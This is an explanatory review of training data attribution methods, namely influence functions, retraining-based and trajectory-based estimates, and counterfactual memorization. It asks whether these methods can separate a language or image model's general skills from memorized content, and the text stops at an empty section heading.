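# Can training data attribution tell a model's general skills from its stored content?

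## What it means to rely on a skill or on a stored example

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each item in a model's training data contributed to something the model does. Researchers use them on language models, which learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, and on models that generate images. The methods bear on a long-running dispute over whether a given output of such a model relies on a general skill learned from a great many examples or on content stored from a few.

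Two questions put to the same model illustrate the difference. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a language model from the company Cohere to calculate (7 − 4) × 7 step by step. It subtracted 4 from 7, multiplied the result by 7 and gave 21. They also asked it for the tallest mountain in the world and its height, and it gave Mount Everest, 29,029 feet.

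A model can't work out the height of a mountain through skill alone. Somebody had to measure it, and the model has to learn the figure from texts that state it. But a model that can handle brackets and multiplication can work out (7 − 4) × 7 without having seen it before. It is hard to tell from the answer whether the model did so, because it may have seen "7 − 4 = 3" and "3 × 7 = 21" so often that it just joined two remembered lines. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) makes the same point about language models in general, noting that any one output is consistent with many pathways, from plain memorization to creative problem solving.

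### What attribution measures

A language model has weights, often billions of them, which are numbers that determine how probable the model makes each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A training example is a piece of text used to adjust the weights, such as a web page or a passage of a few hundred words from one. The loss measures how badly the model predicted an example, and it is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training computes gradients for a batch of examples, moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. All the examples adjust the same weights, and the finished model contains no record of how far each example moved each weight.

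Attribution is an attempt to recover part of that record. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) divides the task into a behaviour to explain, the training items that might explain it, and a measure of influence connecting the two. The query is the model output or behaviour whose training sources someone wants to find, such as the worked sum or the sentence about Everest. The most direct measure would be to retrain the model without a given example and see what changes. That takes a full training run per example, so most methods estimate the change instead. Influence functions, the best-known of these methods, estimate it from gradients.

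People want such estimates for different purposes. Grosse and colleagues want to understand how models generalize, because a system that splices passages together calls for different forecasts and safety work than one that builds on a detailed model of the world. Data deletion is an older motive. The European Union's data protection law gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most early research on removing data from trained models aimed to serve that right. Deng and colleagues add tracing facts to their sources and creating a market that pays data owners for what they contribute.

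Memorization has become a legal question as well as a technical one because commercial systems are trained on copyrighted works, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) reports hearing from prospective plaintiffs who wanted to cite a memorization paper whose headline results Cooper considers invalid.

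### From stored text to general rules

A general skill is an ability that works on new cases and draws on many examples, such as applying a grammatical rule or following a calculation procedure. Stored content is specific text, images or facts from training that the model can reproduce or depends on for an answer.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, formalize this division. They separate the information a model holds about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorization, from the information it holds about the process that produced the data, which they call generalization. Their example is a training text that states the 31-digit value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic may print every digit correctly, so a correct answer does not prove that the model memorized that text.

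To measure the difference they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. If the trained model gives a text the probability p and the reference gives it q, the unintended memorization of that text comes to

log₂(p / q) bits when p is larger than q, and zero otherwise.

If the reference model gives a text a probability of one in a million and the trained model gives it one in two, the text would count as about 19 bits of memorization. The result depends heavily on the reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues use a larger model trained on a superset of the same data, so a famous speech that both models have memorized would count as general knowledge.

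Most model output falls between the two definitions. The clearest case of stored content is a verbatim passage. One experiment extracted all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, from Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and Cooper reprints a near-verbatim page from it. A model would not produce those sentences in that order just from knowing English or how school stories tend to go.

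A model can retell a stored plot in new words. *CopyBench* (2024), a test for literal and non-literal copying, checks whether stories written by language models contain events and characters from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, such as the children's fascination with Boo Radley and Atticus's decision to defend Tom Robinson. Writing such a story takes both some skill at narration and a stored sequence of events. Even wording and meaning are harder to separate than they seem. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for memorization research, the training data contained one of two paraphrases of the same sentence, and after as few as four copies the models began to favor the version they were trained on.

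Facts are harder to classify as skills or stored examples. "Paris is the capital of France" is a specific piece of information, but a model that has learned it can state it in wordings that were not in its training data. For that reason, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) places it between the two. A times-table entry is even harder to classify. A rule generates 7 × 8 = 56, but a schoolchild usually recalls the answer from memory, and a model may do the same.

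Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the weight components to which the average loss over a large amount of ordinary text is least sensitive. Recitation of memorized text fell to between 3 and 16% of its earlier level, while logical reasoning stayed at 95 to 106%. Performance on factual questions asked without a source text fell to 74 to 86%, and arithmetic to 66 to 74%. In one word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model reproduced the original chain of reasoning step for step but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized the sums or whether exact calculation needs weights that little else uses.

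An artist's style also falls between a skill and a stored example. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimate that versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion need 200 to 600 training images of a style or face before they imitate it recognizably. They distinguish this from replicating one particular picture. A model can apply a style to new subjects, as it can a skill, but the style comes from a few hundred images, possibly all by one person, in a dataset of billions. They estimated the threshold by comparing artists with different numbers of images, assuming that every image contributes equally. They did not retrain the models with more or fewer images of an artist's work.

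Grammar is an extreme case of relying on a skill rather than a stored example. A model that writes "the keys to the cabinet are" rather than "is" applies a rule of agreement that almost every page of English illustrates, so no single page could contribute much to the model's grasp of it.

### Cause, content overlap and extraction

Arguments about what a model "took" from its training data often treat three questions as one. One is the causal question of whether the output would change if a given example had been absent from training. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate it with a toy dataset of shapes. A model retrained without two circles and a star still classifies those circles correctly, because plenty of other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars do.

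Content overlap is the degree to which a training example contains the same wording, facts or imagery as the output. Measuring it means comparing the two texts or images, which requires no knowledge of the model.

Extraction means getting the model to reproduce text that it memorized in training. Cooper treats memorization as a property of the model and extraction as a property of its outputs. A match counts as extraction only if it is long enough to rule out coincidence, and the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompt also must not supply the text, because a chatbot told "Repeat after me", followed by the first line of a novel, will repeat that line whether or not the novel was in its training data.

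In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn these precautions into a test. They measure how readily a model produces a training text and compare that with a baseline, which is how readily it produces comparable text that was not in the training data. They infer memorization only where the training text clearly exceeds the baseline. The baseline can be high; on Wikipedia articles, the open model OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from its training data.

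The three questions can receive different answers for the same output. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, show cause without much content overlap. Their model completed a prompt about the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin with "Germany", and the training passage that their method ranked as most influential was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which does not mention Munich. Across several thousand facts, one extra training step on a sentence that states the fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52% on average. A step on a sentence chosen by their influence method raised it by 0.90%, although many of those sentences do not state the fact. The test adds training at the end and removes nothing, so a sentence whose content the model has already absorbed may score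 low for that reason alone. (Chang and colleagues call content overlap "attribution" and keep "influence" for cause, which invites confusion with the wider use of the first word.)

A model can reproduce a text word for word without needing an exact copy of it in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows this. The researchers trained a model and collected the 50-token training sequences whose second half it could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. For every such sequence they looked up, they found near-copies that the deletion had missed. When they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence,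 the new model completed only about 1%, and a larger share of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The completions were only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum, and much material of this kind is boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, found many of its memorized texts among software licences and similar material.

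A model can also depend on a passage that nobody could feasibly extract. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage from a book can count as memorized even when Llama 3.1 70B's chance of generating it is as low as one in 10²⁷, because the model gives comparable unseen text even lower probabilities. Training on those exact words changed the model, but no feasible number of attempts would make it output them.

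### What a method would have to deliver

Suppose an attribution method scores every training example for a given query. The scores can separate skill from stored content only if they reflect causation, meaning that removing the high-scoring examples and retraining changes the output more than removing other examples does. A method that finds passages with matching words is only searching text, and the orchestra example shows how much its results can differ from the examples that influenced the output.

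Ruis and colleagues describe two extremes one might expect to see. In the first, a few documents containing the answer contribute most of the influence. In the second, a broad range of documents each contribute a little, and do so similarly for many different questions. The extremes therefore differ both in concentration, the degree to which influence comes from a few examples, and in how similar the influence is across questions.

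Concentration alone can mislead, however. If a corpus holds a thousand copies of one licence text, each copy adds little and deleting any one changes nothing, just as with a thousand different worked sums. The copies need not be exact. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a text together from partly overlapping versions. Ruis and colleagues also found a result that ran against the simple expectation. In the larger of their two models, the top-ranked documents held a somewhat greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. They allow that this may be noise, and suggest that a model perhaps has to be trained on a fact many times before it stores it.

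The licence copies and the worked sums differ in how widely they influence other queries. The copies affect how the model completes that licence and little else. Sums that teach a procedure should matter about as much for (9 − 2) × 5 as for (7 − 4) × 7, and much less for a question that only looks like arithmetic. A researcher therefore has to run the method on groups of related queries and add up the influence of near-copies before judging how widely it spreads. For a times-table entry or a painter's style, even a perfect method would find a mixture of skill and stored content, so the useful result would be how much of the output remains when particular examples are removed.

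## What influence functions calculate, and what the mathematics can separate

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would affect a model, without retraining it. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. It gives one number for each pair of a query and a training example. What we can learn from that number about skills and stored content depends on how the formula calculates it.

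### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the weights θ with the lowest average loss J over N examples. Let L(z) be the loss on one example z, and let f be the behaviour of interest, such as the model's loss on a query. Removing z reduces its share of the average from 1/N to zero.

The derivation starts by reducing that share only slightly, by an amount ε. The objective becomes J − εL(z), and training would now settle where the gradient of this new objective is zero:

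∇J(θ) − ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. At ε = 0 the original weights solve the equation. As ε grows, the weights have to move until the first term balances the second again. The Hessian H, a matrix that records the curvature of the loss, gives the rate at which ∇J changes as the weights move in each direction. The required move is therefore about εH⁻¹∇L(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. Setting ε to 1/N removes the example completely, and multiplying by the gradient of f converts the move into a change in f:

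f(without z) − f(with z) ≈ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly the example z still pulls on the weights at the end of training, and the pull is weak if the model already predicts z well. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the weights. The weights move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient ∇f measures how much f depends on the weights that moved, and 1/N is the example's share of the average training loss. When f is the loss on a query, a positive result means that the model would do worse on the query without z.

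The derivation holds if the loss has a single minimum and training has reached it. In their survey, Deng and colleagues identify these conditions as a main obstacle to using the formula on large models.

### A model with two weights

A very small model shows what the formula gets right and wrong. It has 100 training examples. Ninety-nine of them share a feature, for which the model predicts the value of a weight a, and their target is 2. The remaining example has a unique feature, for which the model predicts the value of a second weight b, and its target is 5. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the 100 examples, plus a small penalty that pulls both weights toward zero:

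J = (1/100) [99 × ½(a − 2)² + ½(b − 5)²] + 0.005(a² + b²)

Setting the gradient to zero gives a = 1.98 and b = 2.5. The 99 common examples bring a close to its target despite the penalty, while the single unique example brings b only halfway to its target. The curvature is 1.00 along a and 0.02 along b.

With f = b, the formula estimates that removing the unique example changes b by (1/100) × (1/0.02) × (2.5 − 5) = −1.25. If the loss is still divided by 100, only the penalty acts on b once the example is gone, so b falls from 2.5 to 0, twice the predicted fall. The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature along b from before the removal, and the example supplied half of it.

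For a common example, the estimate is almost exact. The formula predicts that a will fall by 0.0002, and retraining lowers it by 0.000202.

Suppose a stands for a skill that 99 examples teach and b for a fact stored from one. The scores then differ by a factor of more than 6,000, which would make the skill and the fact easy to tell apart. The gradients differ by a factor of 125, and the curvature, through the inverse Hessian, multiplies this by 50 because so little else constrains b.

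### When stored content has copies

Replacing nine of the common examples with copies of the unique one raises b to 4.545. Removing one of the ten copies then lowers b by only 1%, to 4.5, but removing all ten still takes it to zero.

The ten licence copies now behave just like the worked sums. Each group pulls one weight toward one target, and no single example matters much. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish the two groups, so duplicated stored content looks like a skill.

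Adding up the scores only partly fixes this. The formula gives each copy an influence of about 0.041, or 0.41 for all ten, but b's entire value of 4.545 depends on them. The sum is too small by a factor of 11 for the copies and 91 for the 90 common examples, because the shortfall grows with the number of examples that teach the same thing.

Memorized text can also score low because the model predicts it well. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the loss that language models normally use. When a model gives a training token the probability p, the gradient of that loss contains the factor 1 − p. At a probability of 0.999 the factor is 0.001, so a memorized sentence can have a very small gradient and therefore a low score.

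They also tested how repetition affects attribution. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented functions that each return a constant value, and varied how many differently worded documents described each function. They measured what share of the right documents each method ranked at the top. Going from one document per function to 50 lowered this share from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a method that compresses gradients by random projection. For EK-FAC, an influence function method explained below, the share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25, a standard text search score based on shared words, did well throughout because the function names are distinctive.

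These results measure retrieval, not causation. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should have only a tiny effect. But those documents should still rank above documents about other functions, and often they did not. In one setting, replacing the usual loss with one that lacks the factor 1 − p, and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share for a simple gradient comparison from 0.01 to 1.00. The new loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate benchmark that checks attributions by retraining, so it helps with more than finding matching text.

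### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. The loss is also flat or curves downward in some directions, where the inverse is undefined or misleading. Researchers deal with this by damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. They usually also replace the Hessian with a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, such as the Gauss-Newton Hessian or the Fisher information matrix.

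In the two-weight model with one unique example, damping reduces that example's estimated influence much more than a common example's. A λ of 0.02 doubles the curvature along b and halves the unique example's estimated influence, from 1.25 to 0.625, while a common example's falls by only about 2%. Merullo and colleagues found that recitation depends on the flat directions much more than logical reasoning does, so strong damping may hide stored text more than skills.

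K-FAC makes the matrix small enough to use. It ignores interactions between the network's layers. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight is the product of its input signal and the gradient at its output. K-FAC uses one matrix to describe how the input signals vary together and another to describe how the output gradients vary together, then combines the two as if signals and gradients were independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix of 10¹² entries. K-FAC replaces it with two matrices of a million entries each, and inverting those two gives the inverse of their combination.

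EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence for models of up to 52 billion parameters, but only for the multilayer perceptron layers. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that the remeasurement did not clearly improve attribution in their tests, and they used plain K-FAC.

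### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Even with a perfect inverse, the formula's predictions would differ from the results of retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) measured this difference by retraining models with one random example removed, 20 times for each model. For logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose loss has a single minimum, the formula matched retraining well. For a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.01, no better than chance.

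Most of the discrepancy came from three differences between the formula and the experiment that it is supposed to stand for:

- Retraining starts from fresh weights and can end in a different minimum, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained weights.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving far from those weights.
- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the comparison model also changes for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

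Two actual errors, from treating the response as linear and from approximating the inverse, were much smaller in most networks.

Bae and colleagues therefore describe a different experiment that the formula does approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained model and adjusts the weights to raise the loss on z, while penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the training data and large movements of the weights. The formula's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the results of this experiment for the digit network, and between 0.52 and 0.99 for four larger networks.

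For a stored passage, the substitute may be close enough, because someone who wants to know whether an output depends on the passage can reasonably ask how the present model would behave if it lost that passage and little else changed. A skill is harder to trace because it may have formed through a large reorganization of the network, and Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss such changes. Examples that helped a model learn a procedure early in training could score near zero once the model has learned it, even if a model trained without them would never have learned it.

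### Objections from tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, prompted the model for a harmful answer and checked whether the example with the highest influence was harmful. On Llama 2, the influence methods succeeded at least 92% of the time when half of the data was harmful, but the best of them succeeded only 7.3% of the time when 8% was harmful. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the query and each example, succeeded about 98% of the time at both proportions.

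The influence methods found an example with the same type of calculation 94 to 99% of the time on simple arithmetic problems, but they found a match only 14 to 54% of the time on grammatical transformations.

One of the reasons Li and colleagues give for the failures is convincing for the models they tested. LoRA models have almost no curvature in most directions, so damping outweighs it and makes the inverse nearly the same in every direction. The formula then does little more than compare gradients. Consistent with this, LiSSA and DataInf, which estimate curvature, often did about as well as a method that ignores it. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC or the attribution of skills learned in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from general text.

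They also argue that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights no further than fine-tuning on harmless data, yet only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. This is a weak argument against the formula, because the formula multiplies the change in weights by ∇f, so two changes of equal size in different directions can have quite different effects on a query.

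The test partly measures content, since it counts a method as correct when the top example belongs to the expected category. However, Li and colleagues also ran a causal check by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, models trained on influence-selected examples did worse than models trained on examples with similar representations, which counts against the particular influence methods they tried. The advantage of comparing representations may not extend far, though. That approach performed poorly throughout Yu and colleagues' tests with invented functions, which used queries worded unlike any training document.

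### Random seeds and group effects

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Removing one example from a large dataset often changes a query's result less than changing the random seed does. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They argue that an attribution method should predict how results are distributed over many training runs, so a poor match with a single retrained model does not show that the method is wrong.

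They also give influence functions a better theoretical footing by proving that the sensitivity obtained by differentiating through a long training run converges to the influence formula, apart from a component in completely flat directions. The proof requires the training steps to shrink over time and the weights to settle in a local minimum, but the loss can have more than one minimum. On a small regression task, the two calculations reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

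The reply describes the average over many runs, not the particular model that produced an output, and someone who complains about a copied passage is usually concerned with that one model. The average can also miss a real effect. In one of the paper's regression examples, removing a data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

A separate objection is that leave-one-out effects can miss group effects, which Sindlinger and colleagues list among the theoretical concerns about the leave-one-out effect itself. Averaging over seeds does not fix this. The model with ten copies has no randomness, yet its exact leave-one-out effects add up to only a tenth of the effect of removing the whole group. The remedy is to decide which examples belong together and remove them as a group, but this requires a judgement about their content that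 the scores do not provide.

### Following the training run

Much of the trouble comes from describing only the final model, so other methods follow the training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on each example's weight. It saves enough of the training run to work backward through it and calculate exactly how the query's result responds to each weight. SOURCE, an earlier method that needs less computation, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each.

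Researchers usually compare such methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which they calculate as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its result on the query.
3. Use the attribution method to predict each of those results, usually by adding up the scores of the missing examples.
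4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order is unrelated to the true one. With 1% of the data missing, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on the fine-tuning of a 2-billion-parameter language model. The best existing method scored 0.25 on the classifier, and existing methods did no better than guessing on the language model.

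Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found a similar order of methods in *Bergson*, where they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. TrackStar, the influence method Chang and colleagues used to trace facts, compresses gradients so that it can search very large datasets.

For each query, MAGIC uses three to five times as much compute as training the model. This is a problem because separating a skill from stored content requires influence scores for many related queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) estimates the influence on many queries with limited compute.

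The estimates in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* still use the same derivatives, so MAGIC's other conditions apply to them too. Training has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's weight have steady effects, and many standard training set-ups are not. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that whether the attributions are valid depends on the training recipe. MAGIC and SOURCE also need saved states from the training run. If a developer releases only the final weights, outsiders can apply these methods to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training.

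Methods that follow training can also be inaccurate because most of them assume plain gradient descent, while developers almost always train with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step and carries momentum from earlier steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected the formula for AdamW and tested it by leaving an example out of a single training step. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example, so the estimates are least reliable for examples the model saw early.

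A high LDS doesn't solve the duplication problem either. If a passage has ten copies in a large dataset, a random 1% deletion removes all ten about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The test therefore almost never includes the one deletion that would show that the passage is stored content. MAGIC's accuracy declines as the deleted share rises toward 20%, because it also extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. In the two-weight model, an exact derivative would still predict a fall of 1.25 when the true fall is 2.5.

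### Concentration and content overlap

Concentration and content overlap can vary independently, as these invented cases illustrate.

| | Low content overlap | High content overlap |
|---|---|---|
| High concentration | A new program in an obscure language, written with rules from its only manual | A passage recited from a blog post that appears once in the data |
| Low concentration | A worked answer to (7 − 4) × 7, learned from many different sums | A software licence recited from a thousand copies |

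A researcher can't place an output in this table from a single influence score. A low score for one example fits both cells in the bottom row. To find the row, the researcher needs the scores of all the examples and must decide which count as copies of one another. To find the column, the researcher must compare the texts themselves, because the formula contains only gradients and curvature, and texts with few words in common can still have similar gradients.

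Knowing the right cell for an output is not enough to tell whether the model used a skill. The program in the obscure language and the recited blog post each depend heavily on one document, but the model learned rules from the manual that apply to new programs. Scores for other queries would show the difference, because the manual should also influence other programs in that language.

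## Removing one example or one source exactly

Influence functions estimate how a model would behave without a training example. Researchers can also measure this directly by retraining the model without the example, or by building a model in parts and switching off the parts trained on that example. Direct measurement takes a lot of compute. The first large study of this kind used image classifiers to test an argument about why an accurate model would depend on single examples.

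### Why a model might need to memorize

Image classifiers often reproduce almost every label in their training data, even the wrong ones, while making many more errors on new images. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained this by treating a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, for example one species photographed in foliage. A few are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains many that appear only once. If nothing else in the data indicates the label of such an image, the model must either memorize the label or misclassify the image, along with similar images it is given later.

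Memorizing an image improves accuracy if its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all images, where n is the number of training images, because another image from that subpopulation is likely to turn up. It helps almost not at all if the image is an outlier that will hardly ever recur. One image is not enough to tell these cases apart, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize the image in both.

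Feldman calculated how much the error rate rises when an algorithm fails to fit samples that appear only once. In a set of 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 items, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the samples appear only once. The best achievable error rate in a task with ten classes is about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit those samples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. The calculation assumes that the model can't predict well on a subpopulation it has never seen. According to a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

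On this account, a model can generalize by storing an example and using it to answer new cases correctly. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can also combine rare features they have memorized.

### Scores from thousands of retrained models

Feldman defined the memorization of a training example i, with image xᵢ and label yᵢ, as the difference between two probabilities:

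mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained without i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that the model gets the label right only if it was trained on that example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used the same difference to measure influence, but tested the model on an image from the test set instead of xᵢ.

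Computing these scores by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Some models were trained on a given example and others were not, so the same models could be used to score every example. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet (a large set of photographs), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 4,000 on MNIST (handwritten digits).

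About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. These images included outliers and labelling errors, but removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

ImageNet had 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training image raised the chance of a correct answer on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and 1,298 of those images appeared in only one pair. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs, involving 8.88% of its test images. MNIST, whose digits vary little, had 35 pairs.

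Feldman and Zhang then removed every training image in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and the affected images accounted for 2.38 of those points. The removed images had therefore improved accuracy almost only on a few particular test images, as one would expect of stored content.

When a training image had this influence on a test image, the two usually had similar content. Pairs with scores above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Most pairs scored lower, and their images looked very similar but usually came from different series. For the other 97% of ImageNet's test images, no single memorized image reached the threshold, so the scores do not show what the model's answers depended on.

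### Counterfactual memorization in text

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the definition to text. For each document, they compared the average next-token prediction accuracy of models that had trained on it with that of models that had not. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models of 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents.

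Oddly formatted text scored highest. A press announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. News reports of specific events tended to score in the middle, and articles generated from a template scored close to zero. One stock-market article, nearly identical to another about a different company, scored 0.036. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, those with more duplicates tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39.

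Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that gives low scores to common knowledge, such as "Paris is a city in France", and high scores to information that only one document supplies. But it also gives low scores to boilerplate that a model can recite because it has seen hundreds of copies. A low score shows that the model can learn the same thing from other documents, whether that is a rule of grammar, a well-known fact or the wording of a licence. The measure therefore separates rare information from common information, which is not the same as separating stored content from skill.

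They also measured each training document's influence on texts the models had not trained on. A typical text received almost no influence from any single document, but a few had one or several strong sources. The strongest example they print is a Reuters article about an archaeological dig that appeared at two nearly identical web addresses, with an influence of 0.378. Two differently worded reports of one ice hockey game had an influence of 0.067. Pairs made from the same template scored low, because many similar documents "split the influence".

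The models trained for 60 passes over their data and began to overfit after about five. Developers usually train large models for far fewer passes, so the size of these scores is weak evidence of how much a commercial model memorizes.

Averaging over hundreds of models causes another difficulty. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that it measures how much a type of model tends to memorize, not what one particular model memorized. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, and avoided retraining by borrowing a method from economics:

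1. Measure how much more probable a batch of text became between the checkpoint just before the model trained on it and a later one.
2. Measure the same change over the same period for text that the model never trained on.
3. Subtract the second change from the first.

The remainder is the batch's memorization, if both sets of text would otherwise have followed the same trend. Larger models memorized more and for longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorization. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorization was strongest for the latest batches. The method gives averages over groups of texts, so it can't identify which document an output came from.

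### Memorized or merely predictable

A cheaper approach is to study only the finished model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a training sequence into a prefix p and a suffix s, and count it as memorized only if it passes two tests:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues the prefix with exactly that suffix. P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after thousands of random prefixes from the training data, and m and n are thresholds. After "The murder was committed by", a model may well write "John Doe", but it may also write that name after many other prefixes. In that case the ratio is low, so the sequence does not count as memorized even if it appears in the training data.

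To check the measure, they selected 50 naturally occurring sequences that end in a name and retrained a small GPT-2 model without each one in turn. The correlation between their ratio and counterfactual memorization was 0.71. They then tested two open model families, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, 55 to 90% of the sequences labeled as memorized by the usual test failed the second condition. The share was highest for short names. Among 1,000 sequences that each occur only once in the training data, the share was still about 40%.

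The measure works well for catching common names, but it can misclassify a skill as memorization. The ratio is high when the suffix depends strongly on the prefix, as the result of a calculation does. A model is likely to write "21" after "(7 − 4) × 7 =" and unlikely to write it after a random passage. If that calculation occurs in the training data, the test could count it as memorized even though the model worked it out. Tiwari and colleagues set n by measuring the ratio on sequences that models can easily predict, which guards against some of these errors.

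The two measures should also disagree about duplicated text. Random prefixes rarely lead to a software licence, so the wording of a much-copied licence would probably have a high ratio and count as memorized, but its counterfactual memorization would be close to zero. The 50 test sequences all ended in names, so the correlation of 0.71 does not show how the measures compare on long boilerplate.

### An image generator with removable parts

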